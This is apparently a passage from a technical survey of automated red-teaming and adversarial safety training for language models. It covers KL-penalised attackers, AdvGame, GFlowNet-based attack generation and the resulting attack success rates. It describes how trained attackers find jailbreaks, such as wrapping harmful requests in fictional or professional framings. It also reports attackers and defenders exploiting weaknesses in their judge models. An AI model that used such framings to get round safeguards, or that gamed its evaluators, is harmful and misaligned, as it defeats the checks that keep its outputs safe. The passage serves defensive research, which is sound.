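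| Distribution | A | B | C | D | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts, p | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.081 |
| Worst case around p, τ = 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.402 |
| Reference generator, g | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.315 |
| Attacker, τ = 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.951 |

The attacker's KL divergence from the reference generator is only 1.30 nats, but its divergence from $p$ is infinite because $p$ never produces D. Training against the attacker would mostly reduce the loss on D, which has no weight under any distribution in a KL ball around $p$. The attacker gives C no weight at any temperature. If training reduced the losses on A, B and D to zero, the worst-case loss over the attacker's ball would be zero at every radius, but the model would still comply with C nine times in ten.

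The fixed support of KL balls, to which Wen and Yang object, is formally less of a restriction when the centre is a language model, because a language model gives every string some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the tilted optimum also gives every option positive probability. That probability may still be negligible, because with rewards between 0 and 1, tilting can multiply a prompt's probability by at most $e^{1/\tau}$, which is 148 at $\tau=0.2$. If the reference generator wrote C once in a trillion attempts, the attacker in the table would write it about three times in a trillion.

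### Writing down the whole set

The KL limit is only one of the conditions on the attacker. Let $V_s$ be the rewrites of seed $s$ that count as valid, and $\Phi$ the parameter settings available to the attacker's network. The implied set contains the prompt distributions that result from drawing $s$ from $\xi$ and then $x$ from some $q_\phi(\cdot\mid s)$ with

$$\phi\in\Phi,\qquad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\xi}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_\phi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,g(\cdot\mid s))\big]\le\kappa,\qquad q_\phi(V_s\mid s)=1\ \text{for every } s.$$

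The attacker can't change how often each seed comes up. If one seed in a hundred concerns some type of harm, complete failure on that seed adds 0.01 to the expected loss. A KL ball around $p$ would include distributions in which that seed is more common. The seeds can also determine what the prompts look like. In one experiment by Hong and colleagues, the seeds were truncated film reviews and the attacker added a few words to each, so every prompt in the set began as a film review.

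The KL limit applies to an average over seeds. Since all seeds share one temperature, the attacker moves furthest from $g$ on seeds where some rewrites earn much more than others. If the defender refuses every rewrite of a seed, the optimum for that seed is $g$ itself. The average divergence can therefore be modest even when the divergence on a few seeds is large. *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Li and Jin, 2026) raises a similar objection to sets whose limit is an average over contexts, because limiting the average need not limit what happens in the context where someone has to make a decision.

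Zhang and colleagues' own method is a close formal precedent for the attacker's set. Their set is centred on a frozen conditional generator, and every other member must come from a chosen family of generators, a property they call "generator-faithful". They limit the distance from the centre within each context, which for an attacker would mean a separate radius for each seed. They measure that distance with the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed transport cost that they can estimate from samples alone, so the centre can be a model whose probabilities are hidden. A KL penalty requires those probabilities. In tests on stocking inventory and on steering around pedestrians, the method reduced regret in rare contexts by 60 per cent and collisions by 50 per cent, compared with trusting the generator. Applying it to prompts would require a ground cost for text, which raises the same difficulties as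 Wasserstein balls.

The validity rule is a hard constraint because a reward of minus infinity sets an invalid rewrite's probability to zero, however likely it was under $g$. This is equivalent to restricting $g$ to valid rewrites and rescaling it before tilting. If $g$ writes a valid rewrite with probability $F_s$, the restriction alone moves the attacker $\ln(1/F_s)$ nats from $g$. When $F_s$ is one in twenty, that is about 3 nats before the attacker has favoured any failure over another. This divergence doesn't affect the optimum under a fixed penalty coefficient, but under a fixed radius it leaves less of the radius for tilting towards failures.

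The last condition, the network's flexibility, limits the set as it did for the learned adversaries in the previous section. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter defender against attackers of two sizes. After training against the 7-billion-parameter attacker, attacks on the defender succeeded 8.1 per cent of the time on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and 31.7 per cent on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised ones. With a 14-billion-parameter attacker, the rates fell to 4.7 and 21.2 per cent. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of flexibility, because the larger attacker also had a different reference generator.

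### Variety and imitation in one penalty

The KL penalty has two effects, which become visible when the divergence is split in two:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,g)=H(q)+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\log g(x)].$$

The entropy term $H(q)$ favours variety, because it is larger when the attacker spreads its probability over many prompts. The other term favours prompts that are likely under the reference generator. Both terms have the same weight, the temperature $\tau$, so a developer who raises it to keep the attacks varied also ties the attacker more closely to the reference generator, which may be poor at producing attacks.

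Hong and colleagues observed this trade-off. A heavier penalty gave them more varied prompts but made the prompts much less effective, which they attribute to a reference model that may be poor at red teaming. They therefore added a separate entropy bonus. If its weight is $\lambda$, and leaving aside the novelty rewards they also used, the optimum becomes

$$q(x\mid s)\propto g(x\mid s)^{\tau/(\tau+\lambda)}\,e^{r(s,x)/(\tau+\lambda)}.$$

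The bonus raises the temperature from $\tau$ to $\tau+\lambda$ and flattens the distribution at the centre of the ball. With $\lambda=\tau$, a prompt that is ten billion times less likely than another under $g$ is only a hundred thousand times less likely under the flattened distribution.

Flattening the centre also makes nonsense more likely. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that when rewards are rare early in training, an entropy bonus can dominate the objective and reduce the attacker's prompts to incoherent text. It therefore applies the bonus only when entropy falls below a threshold. Relying on the entropy already inside the KL penalty had not stopped the attacker from settling on a few repetitive prompts.

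The pull towards the reference generator can be very strong. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) lists three grammatical prompts with almost the same log toxicity reward, between −0.06 and −0.01, but with log reference likelihoods of about −83, −88 and −26. The attacker's target distribution multiplies the reward and likelihood factors, so the prompt at −26 gets more than $10^{24}$ times the probability of either of the others. This ratio overstates the disadvantage of long prompts as a class, because although each extra word makes an individual prompt less likely, there are many more long prompts than short ones.

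Lee and colleagues used separate temperatures for toxicity and reference likelihood, and found them hard to balance. If the toxicity score has too much weight, the attacker is likely to move towards prompts that the classifier wrongly scores as toxic. If the reference likelihood has too much weight, the attacker writes natural sentences that don't make the defender fail.

### AdvGame

In Paulus and colleagues' method, AdvGame, each training step begins with a batch of harmful and harmless seeds from WildJailbreak, and the attacker rewrites each seed twice. A judge model rejects any rewrite that isn't faithful to its seed, and the defender writes two answers to each remaining rewrite. The judge then picks the answer that deflects the request better if the seed is harmful, or complies better if it is harmless. To choose between the two rewrites of a seed, the judge compares the defender's better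 answer to each, with the criteria swapped. The attacker and defender both train on their winners and losers with DPO, each with a KL penalty of weight 0.1.

The attacker's instructions define faithfulness differently for harmful and harmless seeds. For a harmful seed, an answer to the rewrite must also answer the seed, so the attacker can't win by asking something innocent. For a harmless seed, an answer to the seed must also answer the rewrite, so the attacker can't add a harmful demand. These rules matter because the defender has to infer the kind of seed from the rewrite alone, and if a harmful seed and a harmless one could lead to the same rewrite, no answer would be right for both.

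Paulus and colleagues treat an unfaithful rewrite as having a reward of minus infinity, as in the hard constraint above. In practice, a faithful rewrite always beats an unfaithful one, and the defender never trains on rewrites that the judge has rejected. So even if the attacker sometimes produces unfaithful rewrites, the defender's training prompts are faithful except where the judge makes a mistake.

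A reader can tell little from the weight of 0.1 alone about how far the attacker may move, because the judge gives only preferences. AdvGame's DPO version assumes that the difference between two rewards equals the log-odds of the judge's preference. If the judge prefers one rewrite to another nine times in ten, the reward difference is $\ln 9$, and the optimum multiplies the reference odds between them by $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion. If the judge prefers it six times in ten, the factor is only 58. If the judge always prefers the same rewrite, the reward difference is infinite, and no finite penalty can offset it.

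A second version, based on a method called IPO, avoids this by using the preference probability itself as the reward. That probability lies between 0 and 1, so tilting can change the odds by a factor of at most $e^{10}$, about 22,000. The two versions can therefore have very different optimal distributions, even though they use the same penalty weight. The resulting defenders were about equally safe on most tests, which suggests that the theoretical extent of the set had little influence on training.

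The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, for the DPO version on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The first four tests use stored prompts, and the last three search for new attacks on the finished defender.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, stored jailbreaks | 31.6 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 7.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 6.4 |
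| WildGuardTest | 38.6 | 1.2 | 29.7 | 2.1 |
| DAN | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 42.0 |
| PAIR | 45.0 | 7.2 | 42.5 | 9.1 |
| TAP | 48.8 | 10.0 | 49.0 | 12.8 |
| GCG | 61.6 | 25.3 | 42.8 | 24.4 |

PAIR and TAP use language models to write readable prompts, much as the AdvGame attacker does, and both became far less effective. GCG assembles strings of tokens that people often can't read. A penalised attacker rarely writes such text, and Paulus and colleagues deliberately exclude it because a filter for unlikely text can catch it. GCG remained the strongest of the three searches, as one would expect if its prompts lie outside the set, but it also uses the defender's weights, which may explain some of its advantage.

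The DAN result for Llama is harder to explain. DAN consists of readable jailbreaks that people shared online, many of which tell the model to play a character without restrictions. Three other defences, on the closely related Llama-3-8B, cut the rate to 1 per cent or less, so the weakness wasn't inevitable. A version of AdvGame trained with a different algorithm reached 0.3 per cent on Llama, but it answered only 45.6 per cent of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. Some of its apparent robustness may therefore come from refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak.

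The DPO version also made Llama refuse more, though to a lesser extent. Llama's compliance with the same harmless prompts fell from 98.8 to 69.9 per cent, while Qwen's fell only from 100 to 94.4. Paulus and colleagues attribute Llama's refusals to the weaker attacker in its experiments, which they say produced too few harmless requests in the style of a jailbreak, so the defender seldom had to answer one. If they're right, gaps in the attacker's set made the model less helpful as well as less safe.

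### When the reward isn't the loss

Because AdvGame swaps the criteria, its attacker doesn't search for the defender's highest loss. Suppose one rewrite of a harmful seed always makes the defender produce gibberish, and another makes it comply half the time. If gibberish counts as a complete failure, the defender's losses are 1 and 0.5, but the attacker's rewards are 0 and 0.5, so the attacker would favour the second rewrite despite its lower loss. Paulus and colleagues chose this deliberately, but it means that a low attacker reward doesn't rule out frequent gibberish.

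Basing the reward on the better of the defender's two answers steers the attacker towards prompts that work reliably. If the defender complies with B 30 per cent of the time and its two answers are independent, both comply only 9 per cent of the time, so B counts for much less than its loss. D still counts fully because the defender always complies with it. In an ablation (a test that changes one part of the method), this reward produced a slightly better defender.

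Other systems add their own terms. Bullwinkel and colleagues score each attack prompt for coherence, for keeping to the seed's aim and for following a prescribed strategy. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming*, multiply attack success by scores for length, stylistic diversity and similarity to an example attack. The length score falls from 1 to 0.5 as a prompt gets longer, so a long jailbreak can score half as much as an otherwise equally good short one. They added the length score because the attacker was padding prompts with arbitrary text, which made them look more diverse.

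If such terms are small, the DRO interpretation still holds approximately. If reward and loss differ by at most $\delta$ on every valid prompt, the distribution with the highest expected reward in a given set has an expected loss within $2\delta$ of the worst case in that set. In the gibberish example, $\delta$ is 1, so the bound is vacuous.

### Choosing the centre

A developer needs a reference generator that will write attacks, and such a generator may not write like real users. The standard Llama model refused the task, so Paulus and colleagues used a copy with its refusal behaviour removed. They instructed the attacker to simulate "a prompt that a malicious user might write in the wild". The set is therefore centred on a language model's attempt to imitate such users.

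Removing refusals doesn't by itself make a model good at attacking. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as an attacker against GPT-4.1, with one prompt per request. The released model succeeded on 23.3 per cent of held-out harmful requests. Its success rate was 22.5 per cent after training that removed its safety behaviour, and 79.1 per cent after reinforcement learning as an attacker.

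For the defender, though, even an unskilled attacker can be useful. In one ablation, Paulus and colleagues trained the attacker only to format its output correctly, so that it stayed close to the reference generator. The defender still improved greatly, as these attack success rates for Qwen show:

| Attacker used in training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
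| Trained only on format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Fully trained | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |

Prompts from near the centre account for 53 of the 61 points of improvement on WildJailbreak and nearly all of the improvement on HarmBench. The adversarial search accounts for the rest. Replacing a fixed file of prompts with a model's rewrites may therefore matter more than finding the worst rewrites, at least on these benchmarks. A poorly chosen centre could also reduce the improvement more than an imperfect search would.

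The attacker can start from a different model than the one at the centre of the set. Bullwinkel and colleagues first train an attacker against a frozen defender, then use it to begin joint training. They still measure the KL penalty from the original base model, so the attacker begins joint training some distance from the centre.

### How far training gets

Bullwinkel and colleagues' results suggest that training does not always reach the tilted optimum. That optimum is unique for a given defender, so the attacker's starting point would have no effect if training always reached it. But when they repeated joint training with the attacker starting from the base model, keeping the penalty, rewards and reference generator the same, the defenders' average attack success rate rose from 4.9 to 7.1 per cent on HarmBench and from 21.8 to 32.1 per cent on WildJailbreak. Each figure is an average of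 only three runs, and the WildJailbreak results varied widely. They attribute the rise to the untrained attacker being too weak to challenge the defender, because deflecting poor attacks is easier than discovering good ones.

The most common algorithms don't optimise the formula exactly either. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards for that seed. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the gap between them after division is about 4.1 when one of sixteen attempts succeeds, and 2 when eight do. The same penalty is therefore about half as strong, relative to the reward, on the seed where success is rare.

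Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker with GRPO and a penalty weight of 0.005. Taken at face value, this penalty weights a successful prompt $e^{200}$ times more heavily than a failed one. The optimum is then practically the reference generator restricted to its successful prompts, which keep their original proportions. If one prompt in ten succeeded at the start, this distribution would be $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, from the reference generator.

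In Tava's experiment, the attacks on a frozen defender had lost about half their variety after twelve updates of the attacker. Some of this loss would occur even at the optimum, because the successful attacks were less varied than the rest from the start. But training can also concentrate on one kind of prompt for reasons unrelated to the reward. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) shows this in a simple model without a KL penalty, where several kinds of answer earn the same reward but the one that starts out most likely ends up with all the probability. At the optimum of a penalised objective, kinds with equal rewards would keep their original ratio. Yun and colleagues found a similar concentration on easily discovered attacks even with a training method designed to sample from the tilted distribution.

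AdvGame's training stopped after 1,000 steps or 48 hours, whichever came first, and nobody measured how close its attacker came to the optimum. The expected loss the attacker reached is therefore only a lower bound on the worst case over the set.

### Mistakes by the judge

The attacker's reward depends on a judge, and tilting magnifies the judge's errors. Suppose the judge misclassifies the defender's safe answers to B as compliance and gives B a score of 1 instead of 0.30. At $\tau=0.2$, the attacker then puts 0.59 of its probability on B and 0.40 on D. The expected loss is 0.99 under the judge's scores but only 0.58 under the correct scores, compared with 0.95 for an attacker with a correct judge. Much of the defender's training would go into changing answers that were already safe.

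A mistake about validity can remove a prompt entirely. If the faithfulness judge can't read the language of D and rejects it, the attacker is left with A and B, and its expected loss falls from 0.95 to 0.22 although the defender hasn't changed. A judge that is too lenient could instead accept an innocent question as a faithful rewrite of a harmful seed, and the defender would then learn to deflect innocent questions.

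*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) reports a systematic error of this kind. Toxicity classifiers often give gibberish a score between 0.2 and 0.3 at random, and an attacker can learn to collect these scores instead of looking for real failures. A KL penalty discourages gibberish, but it also discourages unusual prompts that are coherent. The paper replaces it with a hard rule that heavily penalises a prompt if the average log-probability of its few least likely tokens falls below a threshold. This changes the shape of the set, because prompts that pass the test no longer gain an advantage from being more probable under the reference generator.

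AdvGame's results also depended heavily on the judge. When the judge scored each answer separately instead of comparing two, the attack success rate against Qwen rose from 4.7 to 14.1 per cent on HarmBench and from 8.5 to 30.8 per cent on WildJailbreak. Yet during training, both attacker and defender had earned higher rewards under separate scoring. A smaller judge also gave higher rewards, and Paulus and colleagues suspect that in both cases the models had learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

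## What the attacker can and cannot produce

An attacker built from a language model assigns some probability to almost every string, so its formal support includes almost every possible prompt. But the defender learns only from prompts sampled from the attacker. The attacker's effective support is the much smaller set of prompts it is likely to produce in the number of samples drawn.

### Formal and effective support

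If a style of prompt has probability $\pi$, then $n$ independent draws all miss it with probability $(1-\pi)^n$. With 1,600 draws, a style of probability 0.01 is almost certain to appear. The draws miss a style of probability 0.001 with probability 0.20, and one of probability 0.0001 with probability 0.85. A style must have a probability of about 0.0019 to have a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once.

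Suppose the attacker in the four-prompt example writes C with probability three in a trillion. C is then in the attacker's formal support, but the chance that it appears even once in 1,600 samples is about five in a billion, so the defender will almost certainly never see it.

A generator with full support can still write one prompt 99.9999 per cent of the time and spread the remaining millionth over all other strings. Full support therefore rules out collapse only in the formal sense, although *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes from it that a KL-penalised generator can't collapse to a few outputs.

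A developer can measure effective support directly by fixing a sampling budget. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker 10,000 attempts for each category of harm in each language, and counts the category as covered if more than 1,000 attempts are distinct successes. It separately scores diversity by the number of topics among the successes, and fidelity by how closely the prompts resemble those of real users. These goals conflict under a fixed budget, because the easiest way to cover a category is to repeat one strategy that works. The method can also mix the attacker's next-word probabilities with those of a model trained on real users' prompts. Giving the user model more weight makes the prompts more realistic but less often successful.

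### A bound for prompts outside the set

Low loss on every distribution in the ambiguity set $\mathcal{Q}$ also limits the loss on distributions near it. Suppose every loss lies between 0 and $M$. Let $t$ be the distribution of prompts that the finished defender meets, and let $q$ be any member of $\mathcal{Q}$. Splitting the prompts into those that are more common under $t$ and those that are more common under $q$ gives

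$$\mathbb{E}_t[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]=\sum_{t(x)>q(x)}\big(t(x)-q(x)\big)\ell(x)-\sum_{t(x)<q(x)}\big(q(x)-t(x)\big)\ell(x).$$

The second sum is never negative, so dropping it can only raise the right-hand side. In the first sum each loss is at most $M$, and the differences add up to the total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}(t,q)$. The difference in expected loss is therefore at most $M\,\mathrm{TV}(t,q)$. Since $\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]$ is at most the worst-case loss over the set, choosing the member closest to $t$ gives

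$$\mathbb{E}_t[\ell]\;\le\;\max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]\;+\;M\,\inf_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}\mathrm{TV}(t,q).$$

Suppose training has reduced the worst-case loss to 0.05, with $M=1$, and no distribution in the set includes the translation D. If one user prompt in ten is D and the rest follow a distribution in the set, the bound is 0.15. A defender that always complies with D could have a loss of 0.145, so the bound is nearly tight. If a user sends only D, the distance is 1 and the bound gives no guarantee.

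The bound improves little if the reference generator can produce a style but almost never does. If it writes the style once in a trillion attempts, every distribution in a KL ball of radius 2 nats around it gives the style a probability of at most about 0.083. A person who always uses that style is then at a distance of about 0.92 from the ball, so the bound is still almost useless.

The bound also requires the true worst-case loss, while a trained attacker gives only a lower bound on it. Total variation compares exact strings. Two models that paraphrase the same request in twenty words will rarely write the same sentence, so the distance between them can be close to 1 even if the defender treats their prompts alike. If the loss depends only on a prompt's style, comparing the frequencies of styles instead may give a much smaller distance. Wen and Yang's bound, which uses a transport distance,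 also avoids comparing exact strings.

### Why reward maximisation collapses

An attacker's expected reward is a weighted average, $\sum_x q(x)\,r(x)$, so it is highest when all the probability is on the best prompt. If several prompts tie for best, any split of the probability among them scores the same, so a varied set of prompts never scores higher than a single best prompt.

A simple model shows why training nonetheless settles on one of the tied prompts. The attacker has one adjustable score for each prompt, and exponentiating and normalising the scores gives the probabilities. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to a prompt's score is

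$$q(x)\,\big(r(x)-\bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the current average reward. A prompt's learning signal is thus multiplied by its current probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the expected-reward objective itself, and *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) describes the mechanism as a feedback loop in which the rich get richer.

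Suppose an attacker starts by writing style X 2 per cent of the time and style Y 1 per cent of the time. Both always succeed, and everything else always fails. Following the gradient exactly gives these ratios:

| Share of attacks that succeed | Prompts in style X for each one in style Y |
|---|---|
| 3% (start) | 2 |
| 50% | 6 |
| 90% | 16 |
| 99% | 51 |

Y works as well as X throughout, yet it has nearly disappeared by the end, only because it started out half as common.

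A KL penalty favours the original two-to-one ratio but may be unable to restore it. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a paper on image generation, points out that training estimates the penalty's gradient from the model's own samples. Once the model stops producing a kind of output, the penalty no longer corrects that output's probability. This happens sooner with small samples. A style with probability 0.01 appears in only about 8 per cent of groups of eight attacks on one seed.

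A stronger penalty slows the process but also reduces effectiveness, as Hong and colleagues observed. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds a similar trade-off in planning tasks and concludes that the trade-off is worthwhile only if the original model is reasonably capable.

### Diversity loss in AdvGRPO

Bullwinkel and colleagues observed this collapse in their system, AdvGRPO, despite a KL penalty of weight 0.1. The entropy of the attacker's word choices fell steadily during training, and the attacks converged on a few framings. Almost all of them presented the request as research for a thriller or crime novel.

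They tried two existing remedies. One adds an entropy bonus to the first five tokens of the attack, which usually decide the framing. The other, OPEFO, rescales the updates so that those that raise entropy balance those that lower it. They trained three 14-billion-parameter attackers, identical except for the remedy, against GPT-4.1 for 200 steps each. They then sampled eight attacks from each attacker for each test request.

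| Measure | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy (nats) | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate (%) | 83.9 | 73.4 | 83.8 |
| Overlap in wording (Self-BLEU) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average distance between embeddings | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The entropy bonus made the wording more varied but lowered attack success by ten points. The attacks used documentaries, screenplays and training courses as well as novels, but each still placed the request inside a harmless fictional or professional setting. Raising the bonus from 0.1 to 0.15 turned the attacks into nonsense. OPEFO changed almost nothing. The comparison shows that the remedies restored little variety, but it doesn't show how much training had removed, because it leaves out the untrained attacker.

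Token entropy is a poor measure of how varied an attacker's strategies are. An attacker that chooses evenly among a hundred wordings of one framing has the same entropy, $\ln 100$ or 4.6 nats, as one that chooses evenly among a hundred different framings. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a remedy has to reward variety in strategy or meaning. Their training rewards whatever framing works reliably and gives no extra reward for finding another.

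The defender's results fit this account. Training against the larger attacker reduced the attack success rate from 23.7 to 1.7 per cent on WildGuardTest, but only from 39.3 to 24.0 per cent on the human-written jailbreaks in DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the narrow range of attacks may be the reason. They also stop training once the attacker's reward levels off, because the defender then risks overfitting to a few strategies. Training the same defender against a more varied version of the same attacker would test the explanation directly, but nobody has done this yet.

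### Sampling in proportion to a target

Lee and colleagues train the attacker to write each prompt with probability proportional to a target score $R(x)$, instead of training it to maximise reward. Their method, a generative flow network (GFlowNet), comes from problems such as molecule design, where researchers want many good candidates. The target distribution is the tilted distribution with two temperatures from the previous section.

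The attacker minimises the squared error

$$\big(\log Z+\log q_\phi(x)-\log R(x)\big)^2,$$

where $Z$ is a single number, learned along with the attacker, that estimates the sum of all the scores. If the error is zero for every prompt, then $q_\phi(x)=R(x)/Z$, and prompts with equal scores have equal probability. The prompts used in training don't have to come from the current attacker. Lee and colleagues take many of them from a store of earlier attacks, so the attacker can relearn a style that it has almost stopped using. Ordinary reward maximisation lacks this protection.

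The method still struggled against defenders with safety training, because very few prompts earned any reward. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage, in which they collect every first-stage prompt that passes thresholds for toxicity and likelihood, then train the original model to imitate those prompts. The collected prompts all count equally, so the final attacker spreads its probability over the successes that the search happened to find. It no longer follows the tilted target and isn't the worst case in a KL ball. The second stage takes less than 5 per cent of the training time and makes the result much less sensitive to temperature.

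They trained attackers against Gemma-2b-it, a small open model, and tried 1,024 prompts from each attacker on that model and on ten others:

| Attacker | Toxic answers from Gemma-2b-it (%) | Toxic answers from the ten other models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation (REINFORCE) | 98.5 | 0 on nine, 90.8 on one |
| GFlowNet, first stage | 11.6 | 4.5 to 43.6 |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85.2 | 22.9 to 77.2 |

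The reward maximiser had the highest success rate of the three attackers against its own target, but it wrote almost the same prompt every time, so a defender trained on its output would have little more than one sentence to learn from. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2b-it on each attacker's prompts, the version trained on the two-stage GFlowNet's prompts resisted the other attackers best, and none of the other versions could resist the two-stage GFlowNet.

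An attacker trained to sample from a target distribution may still miss parts of it. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) notes that a GFlowNet-style method for mathematical reasoning still minimises the KL divergence of the model from the target, averaged over the model's own outputs. This divergence heavily penalises outputs that are improbable under the target, but only lightly penalises missing part of the target. The KL divergence in the other direction would penalise omissions heavily, but estimating it requires samples from the target, which nobody has. Lee and colleagues' store of earlier attacks helps only with prompts that the attacker has already found.

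### Stable-GFlowNet

*Stable-GFlowNet* traces part of the remaining collapse to the estimate of $Z$, which is hard to learn for a space as large as text. The method compares two prompts $x_1$ and $x_2$ from the attacker, so that $Z$ cancels:

$$\left(\log\frac{q_\phi(x_1)}{q_\phi(x_2)}-\log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right)^2.$$

The average of this loss is twice the variance of $\log q_\phi(x)-\log R(x)$ under the attacker. The paper proves that if the attacker has full support, as language models formally do, the loss is zero only at the target distribution.

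A loss close to zero guarantees much less. Suppose an attacker matches the target everywhere except on one style, which should have probability 0.1 but gets one in a trillion. The error in the logarithm is large, about 25, but the attacker writes the style so rarely that this adds only about $10^{-9}$ to the average loss. Training could therefore stop with a tenth of the target's probability missing.

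In tests with small Qwen models as attacker and defender, researchers generated 1,024 prompts with each method and counted the clusters of similar prompts among the successful ones. A standard reward maximiser (PPO) found 3 clusters, the original GFlowNet about 18, and Stable-GFlowNet 134, all with success rates above 90 per cent. A defender safety-trained on the original GFlowNet's attacks still failed on 22.5 per cent of Stable-GFlowNet's prompts, while one trained on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks failed on only 0.03 per cent of the original GFlowNet's.

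Most of the improvement came from changing which prompts the target allows. The table gives the number of distinct successful attacks.

| Condition on the prompts | Estimated $Z$ | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Reward multiplied by reference likelihood | 14 | 20 |
| Threshold on the whole prompt's likelihood | 65 | 78 |
| Threshold on the least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

Replacing the reference likelihood with a threshold increased the count about four- or fivefold, while replacing the loss increased it by 20% to 60%. In this experiment, the pull towards the reference generator limited the attacks more than the difficulty of estimating $Z$ did. Some limit was still necessary, because without one both versions converged on gibberish.

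### Active Attacks

GFlowNet attackers can still settle on whatever attacks are easiest to find. Yun and colleagues give examples from one attacker whose prompts differ in wording but all ask how to find somebody's home. They also measure how often two prompts fall into different categories of harm, because embedding distances can make such a collection look diverse.

Active Attacks changes the defender during the search. After a fixed number of steps, it fine-tunes the defender to refuse all the successful prompts found so far, which removes the reward for repeating them. It then resets the attacker to its original parameters, empties the attacker's store of earlier attacks, and starts the search again. It keeps the successful prompts from every round in a separate collection and trains the final defender on all of them. Five rounds added about 6 per cent to the training time.

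Yun and colleagues fine-tuned four small defenders on each method's prompts and tested them against every method's attacks. The defenders resisted 99.7 per cent of prompts on average after training on prompts from Active Attacks, and 91.0 per cent after training on prompts from an ordinary GFlowNet. The larger Llama-3.3-70B resisted 99.3 per cent after training on prompts that Active Attacks found against a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 70.5 per cent after training on the GFlowNet's prompts.

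Yun and colleagues also report that cross-attack success rose from 0.07 to 31.28 per cent, a gain of more than 400 times. The lower figure is for GFlowNet attackers against a defender trained with Active Attacks, and the higher figure is for attackers from Active Attacks against a defender trained on GFlowNet prompts. Both results favour Active Attacks, but their ratio doesn't measure how much stronger the attacker became, because the defender changed too.

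The attacks stopped becoming more diverse after about five rounds, which Yun and colleagues take as a sign that the search had covered the range of attacks. It could also mean that the attacker had found all it could. Every round starts from the same reference model, so a style that this model writes once in a trillion attempts is as hard to reach in the fifth round as in the first. The defenders' scores on six general benchmarks barely changed, but none of those benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmless requests that look suspicious.

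### Distributional Adversarial Training

Hu and colleagues try to widen coverage without training an attacker. They distinguish model-specific prompts, which exploit a quirk of one defender, from data-specific prompts, which tend to precede harmful answers in natural language generally and should therefore work on many models. Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), looks for data-specific prompts by starting from a harmful answer and working back to the prompt.

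An ordinary language model gives the probability of an answer given a prompt, so finding a prompt for a particular answer requires a search. A diffusion language model can generate either the prompt or the answer from the other. Hu and colleagues give the diffusion model LLaDA-8B the opening of a compliant answer to one of 100 harmful requests and use it to generate the prompt. They sample 1,000 prompts per request, try them on the defender, and keep the 16 that produce the most harmful answers, for a total of 1,600 prompts.

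This selection resembles the CVaR set from the section on f-divergence balls. Keeping the worst 16 of 1,000 samples gives each of them 62.5 times its original share, which is the worst case over reweightings at $\alpha=0.016$. But the selection happens only once, against the defender before training. The filter also means that the 1,600 prompts are not independent draws. A style found in one in ten thousand samples would appear about ten times among the 100,000 candidates, but a prompt in that style reaches the defender only if it ranks among the worst 16 for its request.

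Training then applies a continuous attack to each prompt's embeddings to make the harmful answer more likely. The defender's update raises the probability of a fixed refusal and lowers that of the harmful answer, while a KL penalty keeps its responses to ordinary conversations close to the original ones. Hu and colleagues set the allowed distance in embedding space so high that it has no effect. The number of gradient steps, 20 for Llama and 40 for Qwen, limits the attack instead, so even here nobody writes down the set explicitly.

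#### The fidelity bound

Let $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{diff}}$ be the defender's expected loss, after the continuous attack, on prompts from the diffusion model, and let $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{pop}}$ be the same quantity for the true distribution. Hu and colleagues assume that every loss lies between $-M$ and $M$. They also assume that the diffusion model's distribution of prompts for a given harmful answer is, on average over those answers, within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the true one. Then

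$$|\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{pop}}-\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{diff}}|\le 2M\varepsilon.$$

The argument is the same as for the bound outside the set, and the factor is $2M$ because the losses now span a range of that width. The paper first defines the population as all natural prompt-answer pairs, but the proof covers only pairs whose answer is harmful. The bound therefore does not cover how the defender treats harmless questions.

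The bound also doesn't directly cover the training that took place, because the 1,600 prompts are a filtered sample, chosen for their effect on the defender, and they come from 100 requests instead of the whole range of harmful answers. Hu and colleagues don't estimate $\varepsilon$, and for exact strings it could be close to 1. The bound supports the general idea that a more faithful generator makes training more representative, but it gives no numerical guarantee for the finished model.

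#### Results by type of attack

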